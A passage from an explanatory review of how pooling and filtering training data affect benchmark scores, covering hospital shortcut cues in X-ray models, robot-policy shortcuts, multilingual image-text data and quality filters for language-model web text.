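This pattern matters because some of the declines could have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare makes it rarer in the training data, which can make a network less likely to diagnose it in anyone. Accuracy would then fall for sick patients at both hospitals and rise for healthy patients at both. That does not obviously explain why the results so often favour the sick at one hospital and the healthy at the other, so the hospital cue is the better explanation for most of the 37. Compton and colleagues do not report how often this pattern appeared in the 61 settings that improved, which would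 have shown whether networks were also using the cue there.

Two of their other findings are weaker evidence. In 44 of the 47 declines, the worst group was one for which the cue was wrong, but this was also true of 48 of the 61 improvements. They also found that a simple classifier could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the internal signals of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals that were not in a network's training data. This shows that the cue was available to the networks, but not that they used it to make diagnoses. The cue was easy to find, since a network could identify which of four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at its centre.

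Compton and colleagues plot the AUC of the networks with one and two sources in an appendix, but they do not count the settings in which AUC rose while worst-group accuracy fell. They chose worst-group accuracy because average measures can stay high when a network fails one group, and they point out that AUC would not show differences in performance between sites. The results of Zech and colleagues support this concern, since the pooled AUC of 0.931 was far above the AUC within either hospital.

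*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that isolates the cue better. The researchers took four collections of tissue slides from cancer patients and kept the slides from two medical centres in each. They sampled training sets of a fixed size in which the link between centre and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, ranged from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They always used test slides in which centre and diagnosis were not linked. Hospitals A and B, with disease rates of 40% and 5%, would have a V of about 0.42.

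Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. The number of slides did not change, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fall. The size of the fall also depended on which pretrained model turned the slides into numbers. With two of the six models, CONCH and KEEP, accuracy fell little on one breast cancer collection even when the link was strong.

### Balancing the sources

A common remedy is to balance the disease rates by discarding some healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. In the illustration, B has 50 sick patients, so matching A's rate of 40% means keeping only 75 of B's 950 healthy patients. The pool shrinks from 2,000 patients to 1,125, and the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

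Compton and colleagues tried this in all 108 settings. The table shows how often adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy compared with training on the first alone.

| Collection added | Declines without balancing | Declines with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 10 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| MIMIC | 9 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| NIH | 16 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| PadChest | 12 of 27 | 4 of 27 |

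Balancing reduced the number of declines from 47 to 21. In 45 of the original 47 cases, networks trained on the balanced pool did better than those trained on the unbalanced pool, but they also outperformed networks trained on the single hospital's data in only 33 of those 45. Balancing also makes the disease more common in the training data, so some of the improvement may come from networks being more likely to diagnose it.

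Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital's data had already helped, probably mainly because it reduced the amount of training data. Across all settings, balancing did harm in about a quarter, but in 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the training sets the same size.

The rest of the explanation is theoretical. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can still be linked among patients whose X-rays look alike. Suppose a pale patch on an X-ray can come from the disease or from hospital A's scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, patients with a patch are less likely to be sick if they come from A, because the scanner may have caused the patch. A network can therefore still improve its predictions of disease by guessing which hospital an X-ray came from.

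Compton and colleagues cite a theory that this problem arises when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. They found some support for it in atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for this label, and the networks' internal signals identified the hospital less reliably than for other labels (93% against 99%). This is weak evidence for the theory because it comes from only one label.

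Correcting the data without discarding any has not worked reliably either. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard method for removing differences in average and spread between centres. Across 48 combinations of model and dataset, it lowered their measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 and raised it in 14. It usually helped on one breast cancer collection and nearly always hurt on another, so it may remove information about the disease along with information about the centre. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) proposes matching the sources to the target population, and argues that taking equal-sized samples from each source does not remove the differences between them.

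### When a second source helps

Adding data from a second hospital raised worst-group accuracy in 61 of Compton and colleagues' 108 settings. Accuracy for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, improved almost every time, while accuracy for pneumonia rarely improved and often got much worse. Differences in disease rates between hospitals cannot fully explain this, because the rates varied more for cardiomegaly. Its highest rate among the four collections was about seven times its lowest, compared with about five times for pneumonia.

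Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to detect than pneumonia, so the hospital cue helps a network less. Their networks had a median worst-group accuracy of 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. This fits the theory that a cue helps most when a model is bad at using the intended feature. Compton and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that the hospitals may also have labelled the diseases differently.

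For most diseases, the result was worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Predictions from a statistical model based on the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes, so the model accounts for about a third of the variation. PadChest had the lowest rate for five of the seven diseases, yet adding the NIH collection caused more declines than adding PadChest did.

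Adding a second hospital can also help when the first has very few sick patients, because a network trained only on the first may never learn what the disease looks like. If the second hospital has many cases, their benefit can outweigh the harm from its cue, and worst-group accuracy can rise even though the network also learns the shortcut.

The benefit also depends on where people will use the model. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied models that predict deaths in intensive care, using records from 12 American hospitals. They trained on 1,500 patients from one hospital, added 1,500 from another, and tested on 400 new patients from the first. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 when the test patients came from one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 when they came from another.

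The hospital cue cannot inflate these scores, because all the test patients come from one hospital. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift. As the training set takes in more patients from elsewhere, it may resemble the test patients less, and this can outweigh the benefit of more data. A drop in score after pooling therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut.

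They also looked for a way to choose hospitals before training the final model. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict how well data would transfer between hospitals. How easily a simple classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart was a better predictor, but its correlation with the change in AUC was only −0.30. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. These differences are small for a test of 400 patients, even averaged over repeated runs.

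At that hospital, accuracy for the worst-off group of patients fell from 0.750 to 0.500 when the three similar hospitals were added to the training data, even though the AUC rose. The higher AUC could be hiding harm to that group, but Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833.

Reporting results separately for each hospital removes the inflation in the two-hospital illustration. *ARMD-Predict* *(2026)* describes models that predict antibiotic resistance, trained on pooled data from four hospitals. Adding each patient's hospital as an input changed the median AUC by less than 0.001. Each AUC covered one antibiotic at one hospital. Raising or lowering the predicted risk of every patient at a hospital by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, so learning the hospitals'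 average rates could not have improved these AUCs. The small change therefore doesn't show that pooling was harmless, but it does show that calculating AUC separately for each hospital can keep the hospital cue out of the score.

### Pooled robot data

Robotics researchers pool data because each laboratory can record only a limited amount. Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets from different laboratories into a collection of over a million recordings of robots doing tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot control models trained on it. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different dataset in the collection.

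Xing and colleagues blame the low variety within each of the collection's smaller datasets and the small overlap between them. A camera angle may therefore appear in only one dataset and with only a few tasks, so a model can guess the task from the angle and ignore the instruction.

They measure the link between angle and task by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no angles and no tasks, it equals

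4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, in every combination, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. The angle still reveals which dataset a recording came from, but that now leaves four possible tasks instead of one. Xing and colleagues also proved that the upper limit on the link falls as the datasets share more angles and tasks, reaching zero when they overlap completely.

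In simulations, one training dataset paired a range of camera angles with a set of object positions, and a second dataset paired a different range with a different set. The test swapped the pairings. All three models in this experiment relied less on the shortcut when the camera angles varied more within each dataset and when the two ranges were closer together.

More variety also lowered performance in one case. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, so the angle alone was enough to identify the task. The success rate of the one model they tested this way fell to zero on the swapped pairings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) similarly argues that more data reduces shortcut learning in robots only if it adds the relevant variation.

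They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When the angles were swapped, the arm succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task that went with the angle instead of the one in the instruction. Adding recordings of a third task, filmed from both angles, raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the observed shortcut. Generating artificial views of each original task from the other angle instead raised the rate to 55%. The experiment was small, but adding a third task is practical for anyone who pools data, because it links the two sources without requiring every task to be filmed from every angle.

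## Studies of filtered web data for image-text models

Models that match pictures to captions learn from billions of image-text pairs collected from the web. Their makers first filter the pairs, usually choosing the filter that leads to the best benchmark scores. Several teams have also tested such models on photographs from many countries, so we can check whether the datasets that led to higher scores were also more diverse.

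### How the models learn and why researchers filter the data

OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model of this kind. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that the two lists are similar when the picture and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. SigLIP, a similar model, has the following loss for a picture with list x and a caption with list y:

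log(1 + exp(z(b − t × x·y))).

Here x·y measures how similar the lists are, z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one, and t and b are numbers the model learns. As the lists become more similar, the loss falls for a true pair and rises for a mismatched one.

A trained model can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. To decide whether a photograph shows a stove or a sink, it compares the photograph with a caption for each and picks the closer caption. In retrieval tests, the model must find the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption.

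The captions mostly come from alt text, the description a web page provides for people who can't see an image. Much of it is missing, uninformative or written for search engines. Dataset makers therefore often keep only pairs with English captions, or use an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its caption and discard pairs with low scores.

### English-only data against global data

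In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, a collection of image-text pairs from the web. The first version had only pairs with English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second but with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, using the same architecture and 10 billion pairs for every model. The English-only version is a subset of the all-language version, so there is little doubt that the all-language version is more diverse.

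The table gives average scores in percent.

| Test | English only | Global, original captions | Global, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 |
| COCO, finding the picture | 42.91 | 38.09 | 37.78 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries (GLDv2) | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 |
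| Everyday objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 |
| Concepts from five language communities (MaRVL) | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 |

Models trained on the English-only data scored higher on ImageNet and COCO, the benchmarks researchers most often report, while models trained on the translated global data scored higher on the other four tests. All seven differences between the two versions were statistically significant. Anyone who judged the datasets by ImageNet and COCO would have chosen the English-only data, even though it was less diverse.

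The gain from global data was large for landmarks and between 1.0 and 1.7 points on the other three tests. The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, they mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, they recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

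### Coverage failure

This result can occur without shortcut learning. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western photographs. A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's pictures, so a model can do poorly on pictures of the homes and streets of people the benchmark leaves out without lowering its score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model trained on English-only data recognises 80% of objects in Western photographs and 50% in photographs from elsewhere, while a model trained on global data recognises 78% and 60%. If 90% of a benchmark's photographs are Western, the English-only model scores 77.0% and the global model 76.2%, so the English-only data look better. If only half are Western, the scores are 65% and 69%. The English-only model scores higher whenever more than five-sixths of the photographs are Western.

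This is a coverage failure, in which the benchmark tests the intended ability on some populations but not others. The cow classifiers relied on grass, but a model trained on English-only data may recognise Western stoves by the features its designers intended. Removing shortcut cues from the benchmark would then change nothing, and the weakness would appear only on pictures of non-Western stoves.

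The Dollar Street results are good evidence for this explanation. Pouget and colleagues used only the Dollar Street objects that match ImageNet classes, so the two tests have similar labels but show different people's belongings. Switching the training data from English-only to translated global data lowered accuracy on Dollar Street pictures from North America and Europe and raised it on pictures from Africa and South America. The team did not test for shortcuts, which may also have contributed.

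The fixed training budget probably explains why global data lowered the ImageNet score. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, so every pair from elsewhere replaced an English one, which was more likely to resemble ImageNet.

A benchmark can include many countries and still cover them poorly. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, yet Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their models on it when the captions were in English. They think tourists took most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Twelve of the 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars.

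### Whose data a matching-score filter removes

A filter can reduce coverage even if it has no rule about language or country. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied a standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a large web collection, and kept the 30% with the highest matching scores. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, which would raise their share of the dataset from 35.5% to about 57%.

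Pairs from Western websites were also more likely to pass the filter, though this difference was smaller, and sometimes disappeared, among pairs with English captions. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate of any type of site. Face-recognition software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards.

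Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of groups already underrepresented. Their results for apparent race fit the pattern less well. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate, but White faces, by far the largest group, had the second lowest.

The audit used keywords and software to guess who was in each picture, and these guesses can be wrong. Some groups may also have had lower pass rates because the websites they appeared on had worse captions. Hong and colleagues trained no models on the filtered data, so they could not measure how the losses affected performance.

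Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared models trained on three sets of 5 billion image-text pairs: a sample of English pairs with no quality filter, English pairs selected by CLIP, and pairs selected by a classifier that the team had trained to recognise matching captions. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 30 billion examples, counting repeats.

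| Test | No quality filter | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Dollar Street, naming the place | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

For the last test, the researchers gave a simple classifier ten example pictures per place and had it predict where other pictures came from, using only the image network's output. Both filters greatly reduced its accuracy. But few people need a model to predict where a household object was photographed. The results for naming objects were mixed, with the classifier filter the worst of the three for landmarks and the best for household objects.

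The filter's effect also depends on the amount of training. After 1 billion examples, models trained on the CLIP-filtered data scored 3.5 points higher on ImageNet than those trained on the unfiltered sample, but 4.0 points lower on naming the place. After 30 billion, they were 0.4 points ahead on ImageNet and 10.3 points behind on naming the place. A team that chose between these datasets after a short trial run would have overestimated the filter's benefit and underestimated its harm.

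### Whether an accurate model makes a good filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it filtered training data. They used various CLIP models as filters, trained a new model on each selection, and measured the new model's ImageNet accuracy. One filter worked as well as OpenAI's CLIP even though its own ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

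The quality of the filter's training data mattered more. The team trained filters on 10 million image-text pairs from a curated collection, then replaced a growing share of these with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but even a small share of unfiltered pairs made them much worse at selecting data.

These experiments concern usefulness for training, and they measure it by benchmark scores. They don't show which filter selects the most diverse data.

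Fang and colleagues also trained their best filter further on the training sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, another caption benchmark. In one comparison, a new model trained on the data this filter chose had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, up from 72.9%, but its average over 38 tasks fell from 61.2% to 60.9%. Tuning a filter to a benchmark can therefore make a dataset look clearly better on that benchmark without improving it overall.

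But in a smaller experiment, the same step raised the average by a point. The ImageNet gain also seems to come from more than familiarity with ImageNet's photographs. Data from a filter tuned on ImageNet improved accuracy on sketches and several other variations of the benchmark. Adding ImageNet's own photographs to the training data raised the ImageNet score more but did not help with sketches.

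### When more diverse data also raise standard scores

Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, found that models trained on global data can score higher on ImageNet too. They started with 128 million web pairs, about a third of them in English, and translated every caption into English. They scored all the pairs again with one of Fang and colleagues' filters and kept the top fifth. In the table, the GeoDE score is the accuracy for the region where the model did worst, and all scores are in percent.

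| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| Same pairs, captions then translated | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Captions translated, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |

Translating captions before filtering reduced the share of selected pairs whose captions were originally in English from 58% to 43%. Much of the English advantage without translation therefore came from how the filter scored other languages, rather than from better-matched captions. Translating the captions of pairs already selected lowered every score, so the benefit of translation depended on selecting different pairs.

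Translated captions led the original captions by only 0.9 points on the 38-task average. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) reports that repeated runs on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so two single runs could easily differ by half a point. But Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar gain with a different filter, and the 3.2-point lead over English-only data is too large to be noise. When they trained ten times as long, translated captions still led on ImageNet, but the 38-task averages were equal.

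The supply of English pairs probably explains much of the disagreement with Pouget and colleagues. WebLI has about 10 billion pairs, nearly 80 times as many as the collection Nguyen and colleagues used. The best English-only set from Nguyen's team had just 16 million pairs, so the model trained on each one about eight times. Relaxing the filter to allow 20 million English pairs lowered the average score. Good English pairs had run out, and well-matched pairs from elsewhere supplied new material. In WebLI, global pairs were more likely to replace English pairs that would still have helped on ImageNet.

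Filtering may also have made a difference. Pouget and colleagues used almost no filtering in their main experiment, so poorly matched pairs stayed in the global data. When they filtered out about 60% of the data by matching score, the English-only lead on ImageNet was 0.6 points instead of 2.1. The models in the filtered comparison trained on a tenth as many pairs, though, so the filter may not be why the lead was smaller. Nobody has varied the supply of English pairs and the filtering separately in one experiment.

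### Combining English and global data

A team can use both datasets. Pouget and colleagues tried training on translated global data first and English-only data afterwards, and they also tried mixing the two throughout training.

| Training | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Translated global only | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Global for five-sixths of training, then English | 70.3% | 45.9% |
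| Equal parts, mixed throughout | 69.7% | 48.3% |

They present a short final stage of English training as a way to improve cultural diversity without sacrificing the standard benchmarks. It restored the ImageNet score but erased almost two-thirds of the gain on landmarks. Mixing looks like the better compromise, since it kept about 80% of that gain and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.7 points. However, mixing requires training a new model from scratch, whereas the final English stage can start from an existing one.

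The order in which training data is used also complicates comparisons of datasets. Pouget and colleagues found that the data used in the final stage of training mostly determined the scores, once that stage was long enough. Two models trained on the same pairs in a different order could therefore get different scores, leading to different conclusions about the same data.

### Larger collections

More data does not remove the coverage problem. Wang and colleagues compared 10 billion distinct pairs with 100 billion, training each model on 100 billion examples, so the models with the smaller set saw each pair about ten times. For their largest model, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.1%, and results across the Western benchmarks did not differ significantly. Accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street pictures were taken rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Judged only by the Western benchmarks,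 the extra 90 billion pairs would have seemed to add almost nothing.

The larger collection improved the model's ability to identify where pictures come from much more than its ability to name what is in them. Recognition accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Dollar Street objects, 1.3 for landmarks and 0.1 for GeoDE objects.

A benchmark in one language can similarly fail to measure improvements in others. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that multilingual training left English accuracy intact and improved results in the other languages tested. If the models had been tested only in English, the multilingual data would have seemed to offer no advantage.

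## Studies of filtered web text for language models

Makers of language-model datasets also filter the web text they collect, but they have no picture to compare each text with. They usually train a classifier, called a quality filter, to score web pages and keep only the pages with the highest scores. Models trained on the filtered pages tend to get higher benchmark scores, and dataset makers take this as evidence that the filter has found better text.

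Filtered web text could raise a model's benchmark score because it is better for training in general, because it resembles the benchmark, or because it contains the benchmark's own questions. Better text should help with many tasks. Text that resembles the benchmark should help mainly with similar questions, and leaked questions may help with little besides the benchmark.

### How a quality filter works

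Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe and test the usual procedure. The team, from Apple and the University of Oxford, first released the study in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. The procedure has four steps:

1. The dataset makers choose a reference set, a fairly small collection of text that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or well-written answers to questions.
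2. They train a classifier to tell documents in the reference set from ordinary web pages.
3. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, according to how likely the page is to come from the reference set.
4. The makers keep the top-scoring share of pages, say 10%, and train the language model on those.

For a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, the score is

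p_ref / (p_ref + p_web),

where p_ref is the probability of drawing the document from the reference set and p_web is the probability of drawing it from the web. A document therefore gets a high score if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web, even if it is rare in both.

Suppose solved exam questions make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, while news stories make up 10% of each. The exam questions score 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 0.95, and the news stories score 0.5. A strict filter would keep the exam questions and discard the news, even though the reference set contains five times as much news as exam questions.

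DCLM, one of the web datasets in the earlier comparisons, used a filter of this kind. Its reference set combined answers written by a language model with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. FineWeb-Edu used ratings instead of a reference set. A large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict the ratings.

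### Higher scores, but worse prediction of the reference text

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets and at different strengths. They always kept enough text to train each model without repeating any. For most reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier version of the ARC science test, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a set of mathematical web pages, for which the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, probably because it selected text that was too specialised.

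If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, these models should also have become better at predicting the reference set. The team measured this with the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a model that has learned its training text perfectly, the loss on the reference set is

(entropy of the reference set) + (divergence of the filtered text from the reference set).

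The entropy measures how unpredictable the reference text is, so filtering the web does not change the entropy. A rising loss therefore suggests that the filtered text has become less similar to the reference text.

For every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell as the filter became stricter and then rose again. With two of these sets, OpenOrca (answers from language models) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web text), models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages, while their ARC-Easy accuracy went up.

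No reference set was best for every benchmark. ARC-Easy itself, with about 2,250 questions, was the best reference set for ARC-Easy accuracy. KnowledgePile tended to favour knowledge tests such as ARC, and OpenOrca was closer to MMLU.

Nait Saada and colleagues explain the results by saying that filtering mainly removes noise. Some documents in a reference set look much like ordinary web pages, so they and the web pages that resemble them get low scores. A strict filter discards those pages, which leaves the model little training text like that part of the reference set. In the invented example, the model would train on very little news, although news makes up a tenth of the reference set.

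They checked this by sorting KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models steadily improved at predicting the top-scoring group and became much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring one. The team also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further, for the same number of tokens, on either all of KnowledgePile or only the top-scoring tenth. Only training on the top tenth improved ARC-Easy accuracy.

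This is good evidence that the filter does not simply imitate the reference set, but weaker evidence that the benchmark gain comes from removing noise. The top-scoring documents were also the closest in meaning to ARC-Easy, so they may have helped because they resembled the test.

A comparison with another selection method also fits both explanations. Importance sampling chooses web pages so that the mixture matches the reference set as closely as possible, so in the invented example it would aim for 10% news. Models trained on the pages it chose predicted the reference set better than models trained on the quality filter's pages. They also had higher ARC-Easy accuracy when ARC-Easy was the reference set, but the quality filter led to higher accuracy when the reference set was OpenOrca.

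The team also tested whether filtering can improve on training directly on plentiful reference text. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web collection and treated this selection as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the new reference set to filter the web collection again, kept the top 1%, and trained a model that reached 53.8%. Much of the gain may come from stricter selection, since accuracy had already risen with filter strength in the earlier experiments. But the result shows that filtering can still help when there is enough reference text to train on.

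### Whether "cleaner" data help with dirtier text

Nait Saada and colleagues count dataset A as better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text at least as well as a model trained on B does. Their test is based on the everyday idea that better learning material helps with harder cases too. For example, someone who learned to read from clearly printed books should cope with smudged pages better than someone who learned only from smudged pages.

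With perfect training, A could never have an advantage, because training on B would be the best way to learn B's text. In practice, training has a limited number of steps, and cleaner text can make those steps more effective.

The team first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled by randomly shuffling the tokens in some documents and varying the share of shuffled documents. Training on text with fewer shuffled documents mostly helped models predict text with more of them, except when the training text had no shuffled documents. The pattern held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so researchers can check it with small models, which take less compute.

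They repeated the test with web pages ranked by the OpenOrca filter, and the pattern disappeared. When they divided the pages into separate groups by score, models trained on the middle groups did best, and predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those pages. The team suggests the middle groups may have been more diverse.

A dataset can fail this test and still be useful, since someone who wants a model to answer science questions may not care how well it predicts shopping pages. But the result is evidence against treating the filter's score as a general measure of text quality. The gains in accuracy were real, but they show only that the filtered text was more useful for certain benchmarks.

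### Style shortcuts in the filter

A quality filter is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn shortcuts too. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most pages in the web collection that Nait Saada and colleagues used, so length separates the two collections well. The classifier learned to give short documents higher scores, although a short page is not necessarily a good one. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team trained the classifier with web pages of similar length.

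Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether writing style has a similar effect on filters that are supposed to recognise educational text. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and told a language model to rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. Three filters then scored the original and rewritten versions from 0 to 5. The last column gives the share of pages that scored 2 or lower before rewriting but reached the usual cut-off of 3 afterwards.

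| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the last column. Its abstract says that FineWeb-Edu's filter would change its decision on about 7% of pages, but the main text gives 6% for that filter and over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The table uses the figures from the main text. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, since all three filters let in at least 5% of pages after a change meant to affect only style.

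Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 from each with FineWeb-Edu's filter. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in every subject. The original pages' scores also varied widely by subject, with science among the highest, so a filter with a fixed cut-off will change the mix of subjects in a dataset as well as the standard of writing.

Part of the higher score may be deserved. A rewritten page can be better organised and free of menus and advertisements, which would make it more useful to a learner. The three filters also read at most 512 tokens, so more of a long page's content would fit if the rewriting shortened it. The language model may also have added or dropped information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors.

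The researchers traced some of the problem to the ratings that such filters learn from. Three students independently rated each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as the language model. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap is probably different for typical web pages, because the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting and then balanced the sample across the language model's ratings. Pages rated 4 or 5 would be much rarer in a random sample.

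The experiment shows that style affects the filter's output, but not that this harms language models, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any on the rewritten pages. Other teams have rewritten web text in Wikipedia style to improve training data, so a filter that favours the style could even help.

### How strict a filter should be

Concern about filtering too much is older than these studies. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, imitated OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which discarded about 98.7% of the web text. Gao's versions discarded between 41% and 93%. Each version produced 40 gigabytes of text, and Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

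Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose with moderate filtering and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model. The best filter strength varied by task, and some tasks showed no clear trend.

Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A page with a fairly high score is probably better than an average page. But many of the very highest-scoring pages may score well because they share superficial features with the reference set.

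To see what the filter was discarding, Gao used another classifier to find text that resembled books. The share of such text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test based on passages from books, also fell, but only under stricter filtering. Text resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern but disappeared sooner. The reference set, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, contained few novels or medical papers, so the filter removed good text of those kinds.

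Nait Saada and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising under strict filters for most of their reference sets. They ran most of their experiments on ARC-Easy and used several reference sets made of questions and answers, while Gao averaged over a broader range of tasks, with a reference set that resembled few of them. The two results are compatible because a filter can keep improving scores on one kind of task long after it has begun to remove text that would help with others.

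The best filter strength also depends on how much computing power is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, which followed DCLM's recipe, kept 2.1%. They trained models of various sizes for various lengths of time and measured the loss on three other text collections. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six when computing power was low, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

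The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so long training meant repeating them many times. Filtering made each token more useful on average but also removed information that a large model could have used. As with the filtered image-text pairs, the result of a comparison therefore depends on the training budget.

Mohri and colleagues found that even adding junk text could improve a model. They shuffled the words within each of several additional web pages and added these pages to the sample. Sufficiently large and well-trained models then predicted ordinary text better than models trained on the original sample alone. These shuffled pages were added to intact ones, whereas in Nait Saada and colleagues' experiment shuffled documents replaced intact ones. A shuffled page also still shows which words tend to appear together.

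This is not yet a reason to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens in their web collection would beat a fairly standard filter at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

### When the data contain the test

Some web pages, such as those on exam preparation sites, include benchmark questions with their answers. A filter that selects for educational text or clear answers may well score these pages highly.

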